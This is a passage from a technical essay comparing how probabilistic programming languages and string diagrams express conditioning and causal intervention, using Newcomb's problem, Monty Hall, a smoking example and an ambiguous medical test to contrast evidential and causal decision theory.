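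This lack of direction is harmless for conditioning, but it removes information that a causal theorist needs, because the same program fits stories in which she would choose differently. In the usual story, the predictor has examined her and nothing she does can change the prediction, so she takes both boxes. In another story, the predictor guesses by tossing a coin, and after she has chosen, the organiser cancels the game without payment if the guess was wrong. The program fits this story too, since every game that goes ahead has a correct prediction, but her choice now affects whether the game goes ahead. One-boxing has an even chance of paying $10 and two-boxing an even chance of paying $1, so CDT values them at $5 and 50 cents and recommends one-boxing.

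Wolpert and Benford accept the lack of direction as a feature of Newcomb's problem itself. They argue that the paradox and its resolution stay the same if the algorithm makes its "prediction" *after* the choice. That follows if the problem is only about joint probabilities. Two-boxers would object that a later prediction could depend on the choice, and then they would have no reason to take both boxes.

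EDT translates almost directly into the language. Di Lavore and Román define its recommendation as the act x for which adding "OBSERVE(choice = x)" and normalising gives the highest average utility, which is Jeffrey's formula written as a program. Further observations encode whatever else the agent knows. In the smoking lesion example, smoking is evidence of cancer if the program samples the gene and then samples smoking and cancer from the gene. If the program also samples the craving, makes smoking depend on it and observes that the agent has it, smoking is no longer evidence of cancer. The tickle defence therefore adds one sampling statement and one observation, and a reader can see whether a model includes them. Di Lavore and Román's diagram of the lesion case has no observed craving, so EDT advises against smoking.

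The language has no statement for CDT. Replacing the random choice with a fixed "one" is not an intervention, because the check that follows still deletes every case in which the prediction differs. One-boxing still gives $10 and two-boxing $1, as if we had conditioned. Diagrams can mark the difference between conditioning and intervening. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), for example, draws the joint distribution of A and B and the distribution of B under do(A) as two distinct diagrams. But turning the first into the second requires removing the mechanism that produces A, and the language's check can't do this because comparing two values only removes possibilities. Di Lavore and Román leave interventions and a comparison of the theories to later work.

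A user can still obtain CDT's numbers by writing a different program that fixes the choice, samples the prediction from its unconditional probability and leaves out the check. If the two predictions are equally likely, one-boxing is then worth $5 and two-boxing $6. To write that program, however, she must already have decided that the choice does not affect the prediction, which the original program does not specify.

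## Putting interventions into a formal language

A user of an observation-only language has to rewrite the program by hand to get CDT's figures for Newcomb's problem. Researchers have tried two ways to build this step into the language. One adds an operation that edits the program, or a command with the same effect. The other keeps the existing commands and changes the point at which the program rescales its probabilities.

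### Cutting a diagram

In a string diagram for the common-cause version of Newcomb's problem, one box produces the agent's disposition. Copies of it go to two other boxes, one producing her choice and the other the contents of Newcomb's opaque box. To intervene on a variable, Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, cut the wires into its box and replace the box with one that picks every value with equal probability, as in a randomised trial. After we do this to the agent's choice and condition on one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.5, because the choice no longer depends on her disposition. Replacing the choice's box with one that always outputs one-boxing gives the same result in one step.

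Their method builds on a 2013 thesis by Brendan Fong and keeps the diagram separate from the probabilities. The diagram shows only which processes feed into which. An interpretation assigns each box a table of conditional probabilities, and multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution. The cut changes the diagram, and the interpretation turns the altered diagram into a new distribution.

Nobody could define the cut on the distribution alone. Compare two short programs:

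- choice ← UNIFORM{one, both}; prediction ← the same as the choice with probability 0.9
- prediction ← UNIFORM{one, both}; choice ← the same as the prediction with probability 0.9

The two programs produce the same joint distribution, like the two causal graphs that shared one table. If we replace the line for the choice with "choice ← one", the prediction is "one" with probability 0.9 in the first program but 0.5 in the second, so no operation that takes only the distribution as input could return both answers.

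This limits how a user may simplify a program before intervening. She can rearrange copies and discard unused values, because those changes don't affect the result of the cut. But she cannot use Bayes' rule to reverse the order of sampling, because that turns one of these programs into the other.

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi give the example of a scientist and a tobacco company who accept the same data, in which 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. The scientist's diagram has only a wire from smoking to cancer. The company adds a hidden factor that feeds into both. If we cut the wires into smoking, the scientist's diagram still gives 30% and 10%, but the company's could give equal rates for both groups. The company's diagram is the more cautious choice, because it also allows smoking to be the main cause.

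The published program for Newcomb's problem connects the choice to the prediction only through a check, so there is no causal link for an intervention to remove. Before intervening, the user has to decide whether one variable causes the other or both have a common cause, and replace the check with a process that generates them that way.

In recent work, cited earlier for the proof that deleting arrows and replacing mechanisms remove the same dependencies, Makhija also considers graphs with arrows that the mechanisms ignore. Surgery on the drawn graph leaves exactly the true dependencies after every intervention only if there are no such arrows. These arrows do not change any calculated outcome, but they can suggest an influence that isn't there. Makhija also proves that when two interventions set the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one, and that how a series of interventions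 is grouped does not affect the result.

Sargsyan (2026), in *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, examines Mahadevan's proposal to treat an intervention as a part of the original model. Sargsyan objects that the event "X = x" is the same event whether someone observes it or brings it about. Picking out the part of the model in which X already equals x is conditioning, whereas an intervention keeps all the variables and changes a mechanism.

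Sargsyan's computer-checked example is in effect Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. A hidden factor equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both equal it. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X to 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden factor corresponds to the agent's disposition, X to her act and Y to the contents of the box. When evaluating the act X = 1, CDT therefore uses p as the probability that Y = 1, while EDT uses 1.

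Other researchers have extended the diagrams. Lorenz and Tull cover a broader class of causal models in *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023). In *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022), Yin and Zhang derive a general form of Pearl's *do-calculus*, his rules for simplifying expressions that contain do( ).

### Separate commands for observing and doing

Chitta Baral, Michael Gelfond and Nelson Rushton designed P-log, a language with one command for observing and another for acting. As they explain in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, a P-log program consists of logical rules, random selections and probabilities, which together generate a set of possible worlds. If the program gives no reason to prefer one value of a variable over another, P-log makes the values equally likely.

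The command obs(open = 2) removes every world in which the host opens some other door. The command do(open = 2) sets the variable to 2 and switches off the rule that normally selects its value. P-log switches the rule off using *default negation*, under which "not A" holds whenever the program gives no grounds for believing A. *LPMLN, Weak Constraints, and P-log* (2025) translates a four-door P-log version of Monty Hall into another language. In that version, the rule for the host's choice applies only if "not Intervene(Open)" holds. The ban on opening the player's door or the car's door has the same condition, so an intervention can open a door with the car behind it.

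Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each of the four doors, the player has picked door 1, and the host is equally likely to open any of the doors he may open.

| Commands | Car behind 1 | Car behind 2 | Car behind 3 | Car behind 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obs(open = 2) | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| do(open = 2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| do(open = 2), then obs(car is not behind 2) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

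The middle row includes a world that did not exist before the intervention, in which door 2 is open and the car is behind it. Conditioning can never add a world. Baral, Gelfond and Rushton call a system that can add worlds *probabilistically non-monotonic*, and in their system ordinary information can also add them. In one of their programs, a variable equals 1 unless circumstances are abnormal, in which case it takes one of three values at random. At first its only possible value is 1. If the user adds the fact that circumstances are abnormal, two new worlds appear and the probability that the variable equals 1 falls to 1/3.

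When the common-cause version of Newcomb's problem is written in P-log, the probability that the box is full is 0.9 after obs(choice = one) and 0.5 after do(choice = one). EDT's calculation uses obs and CDT's uses do, so a reader can tell from that one word which calculation a program makes.

In P-log, the user has to decide what the contents depend on, because a probability statement gives the chance that a selection *causes* a value under certain conditions. If she writes that they depend on the choice itself, do(choice = one) gives 0.9 as well. The original version of the language also allows only finitely many random selections, but it has been used on large problems, such as diagnosing faults in a space shuttle control system with 12 tanks, 44 jets and 66 valves.

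### Why observations are not enough

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what we would expect on *seeing* something, what would happen if we *did* something, and what would have happened if we had done something *else*. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the *causal hierarchy theorem* in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021). It states that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next, because some other model gives the same answers to every question at the lower level and a different answer to some question at the higher one. "Almost every" means that there can be exceptions, but a model picked at random would have probability zero of being one.

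The two short programs above show the difference between seeing and doing. To illustrate the difference between doing and the third level, suppose that half of all patients would recover if given a pill, and half would recover if not. The pill might do nothing, or it might cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. Every randomised trial would give the same figures in both cases. But if a patient takes the pill and does not recover, she would have recovered without it only in the second case.

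EDT needs answers only at the level of seeing, while CDT, in Pearl's version, also needs answers at the level of doing. A two-boxer's claim that she would have found nothing if she had taken one box is at the third level.

In an observation-only language, the meaning of a program is a subdistribution, which belongs to the level of seeing. The theorem implies that no command defined only on these subdistributions could perform interventions correctly in general. A language that handles interventions must also use information such as the program's text, a causal graph, or the user's assumptions about either. With suitable assumptions, observed data can still be enough to calculate the effect of an intervention, as in the smoking and tar example below.

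### Rescaling inside a group

An observation-only program keeps a running subdistribution and normalises it once, at the end. Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2026), in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, instead normalise at every step. If the user groups several steps into a subprogram, the language normalises the group's result before combining it with the rest. This grouping can change the final result, so normalised steps, unlike addition, are not *associative*.

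The main example is Monty Hall. The program picks a position for the car, has the host open a door, and observes that he opened Left. If the steps run in order, the joint probabilities for Middle and Right are 1/6 and 1/3, and normalising gives the usual 1/3 and 2/3. If the user instead groups the host's action with the observation, the language runs these two steps as a separate problem for each position of the car and normalises the result.

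| Car behind | Prior | Chance that the host opens Left | That chance after normalising the group | Posterior without grouping | Posterior with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Right | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the car is behind Middle, the host opens Left with probability 1/2, and normalising the group raises that probability to 1. If the car is behind Left, the observation always fails and there is nothing to normalise. Middle and Right therefore keep their equal priors, and switching has no advantage.

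Suppose the show's producers want a game in which the host opens Left, and they keep trying until they get one. Without grouping, they start over and hide the car again whenever he opens Right. With grouping, they leave the car where it is and ask him to choose again until he opens Left. They abandon the game only if the car is behind Left, because he would then never open that door.

Di Lavore and colleagues suggest reading the grouped program as an intervention that forces the host to open Left, with the game stopping if he can't. On this reading, the open door gives no evidence about whether the car is behind Middle or Right, because the host had to open Left in either case. This matches the answer for Monty Fall, where the host slips and happens to reveal a goat.

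The grouped program, however, differs from do(open = Left). A plain intervention opens Left even if the car is there, so the probability that the car is behind each door stays at 1/3. The grouped program excludes the case where the car is behind Left, even though no one has looked there. It gives the same result as intervening and then observing a goat only because the rules let the host open Left exactly when there is a goat behind it and the player has not picked it.

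Di Lavore and colleagues also describe grouping more neutrally, as the removal of impossible cases. The program keeps every state in which the observation could have occurred and does not account for how likely it was in each. The player does the same when she conditions on "the car is not behind Left" and forgets the protocol. The grouped program can therefore be a correct model of a forced host but an incorrect model of the usual one, so the user still has to know which kind of host she is modelling.

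### An unclear medical test

Grouping also distinguishes Pearl's rule for uncertain evidence from Jeffrey's. Suppose a third of patients have an illness, and a test is positive for 3/4 of ill patients and 1/2 of healthy ones. The joint probabilities are as follows.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Healthy | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 7/12 | 5/12 |

The probability of illness is 1/4 ÷ 7/12 = 3/7 after a clear positive and 1/12 ÷ 5/12 = 1/5 after a clear negative. Di Lavore and colleagues consider a patient whose result is hard to read, and suppose that such a reading "means positive 75% of the time".

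Pearl's rule multiplies the probabilities of the positive cases by 3/4 and those of the negative cases by 1/4, then normalises all the cases together. The total weight for illness is 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/12 × 1/4 = 5/24, and the total for health is 1/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 8/24. The probability of illness is therefore 5/13, or about 38.5%.

Jeffrey's rule groups the ordinary test as a subproblem. It works out the probability of illness separately for a positive and a negative result, and then averages them with weights of 3/4 and 1/4:

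3/4 × 3/7 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 13/35, or about 37.1%.

The two rules interpret "75%" differently. For Pearl, it describes how strongly the unclear reading favours a positive result, before we account for how common positive results are. The reading is three times as likely if the true result is positive as if it is negative. Since 7/12 of results are positive, the reading raises the probability of a positive from 7/12 to 21/26, or about 81%. For Jeffrey, 75% is the final probability that the result is positive, once we have taken everything into account.

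Putting 21/26 into Jeffrey's rule instead of 3/4 gives 21/26 × 3/7 + 5/26 × 1/5 = 10/26 = 5/13, the same as Pearl's answer. So the doctor has to find out how the laboratory got its figure. If it followed up patients like hers with unclear readings and found that 75% were positive, she should use Jeffrey's rule. If it compared how often known positives and known negatives produce such readings, she should use Pearl's.

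Di Lavore and colleagues cite Bart Jacobs, who describes Pearl's rule as making the evidence more probable and Jeffrey's as reducing the mismatch between the prediction and the evidence. In this example, Pearl's rule raises the weight of positive results above 75%, while Jeffrey's sets it at the stated 75%.

### Why grouping has to matter

One might hope for a better way of normalising that gives the same answer however the user groups the steps. A small example shows why this is so hard. Consider two programs, each of which sometimes fails:

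- With probability 2/3, run a subprogram that returns x half the time and otherwise fails. With probability 1/3, return y.
- With probability 1/3, return x. With probability 2/3, run a subprogram that returns y half the time and otherwise fails.

Both programs return x with probability 1/3, return y with probability 1/3, and fail with probability 1/3. If we normalise at the end, x and y each have probability 1/2 in both programs. If we normalise the subprograms first, x has probability 2/3 in one program and 1/3 in the other. A rule therefore cannot both normalise subprograms first and give the same result for any two programs with the same total probabilities.

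Di Lavore and colleagues use this argument to prove an impossibility theorem. They consider every way of turning a random process that may fail into either a normalised distribution or a complete failure. Only one, which they call *black-hole semantics*, satisfies all the usual laws for combining steps. Under it, as in the framework that Shah Mohammed studies, any chance of failure makes the whole program fail, so it cannot handle Monty Hall. Ana Sokolova and Harald Woracek proved an equivalent result in 2018.

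A language can avoid the problem by keeping subdistributions and normalising only at the end. But it then needs a separate "normalise" command to express Jeffrey's rule, and that command makes grouping matter again. Di Lavore and colleagues prefer to let grouping matter from the start. The choice seems mainly notational, since a user who can put a "normalise" command around any part of a program can do the same calculations.

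The theorem does not mean that grouping always changes the answer. For three steps in a row, it makes no difference if any of these conditions holds:

- The first step involves no chance.
- The second step involves no chance.
- The third step cannot fail.

In Monty Hall, all three conditions fail because the car's position is random, the host's choice is random and the observation can fail. The host's choice is not random if he strictly prefers one door to the other. Let q again be the probability that he opens Left when the car is behind Middle. Without grouping, the posterior for Middle is q/(1 + q).

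| q | Posterior for Middle without grouping | Posterior for Middle with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | about 0.01 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two columns agree at q = 0 and q = 1, as the theorem requires. But the grouped answer jumps from 0 to 1/2 as soon as there is any chance that the host would open Left. This jump is awkward if we interpret grouping as forcing the host to open Left. If someone else forces Left open, the host's own preferences should not affect what we learn about the car from the open door.

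Grouping also makes no difference if a program records only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. In Monty Hall, for example, both versions leave Middle and Right as the possible positions.

### Calculating interventions from data

Di Lavore and colleagues use grouping more successfully to derive two of Pearl's results about when observed data are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. They represent the intervention by replacing a variable with a constant, as in diagram surgery. They then prove that the altered program gives the same answer as one that only samples from the observed data and makes observations.

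The *back-door* formula applies when we can observe everything that influences both the act and the outcome. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, we have records of past participants that include their dispositions, and that people act on their dispositions 90% of the time. We can predict the effect of do(one box) with this program:

1. Draw a person from the records and keep only her disposition.
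2. As a group, draw another person, observe that he has the same disposition and took one box, and return the contents of his box.

The person we draw in step 1 is equally likely to be disposed to take one box or both. If she is disposed to take one, the matching one-boxer found a million. If she is disposed to take both, the matching one-boxer acted out of character and found nothing. The probability of a full box is therefore 0.5, the same as with the cut. If we removed the grouping and normalised only at the end, people disposed to one-box would find a match nine times as often as people disposed to two-box, and the answer would be EDT's 0.9 instead of CDT's 0.5.

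The *front-door* formula works even when the common cause is hidden, if we can observe a step between the act and the outcome. In Pearl's example, that step is tar in the lungs. Assume that smoking affects cancer only through tar, and that a hidden gene influences smoking and cancer but affects tar only through smoking. Suppose half the population smokes, 90% of smokers have tar, and 10% of non-smokers do. The table gives the share of each group who get cancer.

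| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 62% | 42% |
| Non-smokers | 38% | 18% |

Overall, 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, but the gene may account for part of the difference. To remove its influence, we first work out what tar does. Among smokers and among non-smokers alike, people with tar have a cancer rate 20 points higher. Averaging over the whole population, half of whom smoke, gives a risk of 50% with tar and 30% without it. Then we combine these risks with the effect of smoking on tar:

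P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48

P(cancer | do(don't smoke)) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32.

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 16 points, and the gene accounts for the other 24. Written as a program, this calculation takes three draws from the same data. The first conditions on smoking and returns a tar level, the second returns a random person's smoking status, and the third conditions on that status and that tar level and returns a cancer outcome.

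Jacobs and colleagues reach the same formula with diagrams. They split the joint distribution into two processes. One turns smoking into tar, and the other is a "comb", which has a gap in the middle where the tar fits. This separation lets them cut the connection between the gene and smoking without knowing anything more about the gene.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the formulas rely on causal assumptions as well as data. If the gene also affected tar directly, the same table could fit a different effect of smoking. The formulas also need data on every combination they use. If nobody disposed to take both boxes ever took only one, the back-door program could not find a match for such a person.

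### Evidential and causal readings of a choice

In their abstract, Di Lavore and colleagues write that non-associativity lets their approach express "both evidential and causal interpretations". They support this with results about observations, interventions and rules for updating, but do not work through a decision problem or prove that one grouping gives EDT and another gives CDT.

Newcomb's problem shows that the correspondence would not hold in general. Suppose a program samples the agent's disposition, fills the box, samples her choice and observes that she took one box. Without grouping, the program gives EDT's answer. The natural way to try to get CDT's answer is to group the choice with the observation, by analogy with the forced host. Whether this works depends on why the predictor is wrong 10% of the time. The table gives the value of one-boxing, then of two-boxing, when the two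 dispositions are equally common.

| Source of the errors | No grouping | Choice grouped with observation | Constant in place of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People act against their dispositions 10% of the time | $900,000, $101,000 | $500,000, $501,000 | $500,000, $501,000 |
| The predictor misreads dispositions 10% of the time | $900,000, $101,000 | $900,000, $101,000 | $500,000, $501,000 |

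In the upper row, people with either disposition sometimes take one box, so grouping keeps both dispositions at their prior probability of 1/2. In the lower row, the disposition determines the choice. Someone disposed to take both boxes could never have taken one, so the group fails for her and the program drops her case. Only people disposed to take one box remain, and 90% of them have a full box.

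Grouping fails in the same way in Sargsyan's example, where X always copies the hidden factor. It gives 1, as conditioning does, although the intervention should give p. The theorem about grouping explains both failures, because grouping makes no difference when the second step involves no chance. This is a serious limitation for a causal theorist, since Schwarz's objection to treating choices as interventions involves an agent of this kind, whose disposition fully determines what she does. For her, replacing the choice with a constant gives CDT's answer, but grouping gives EDT's.
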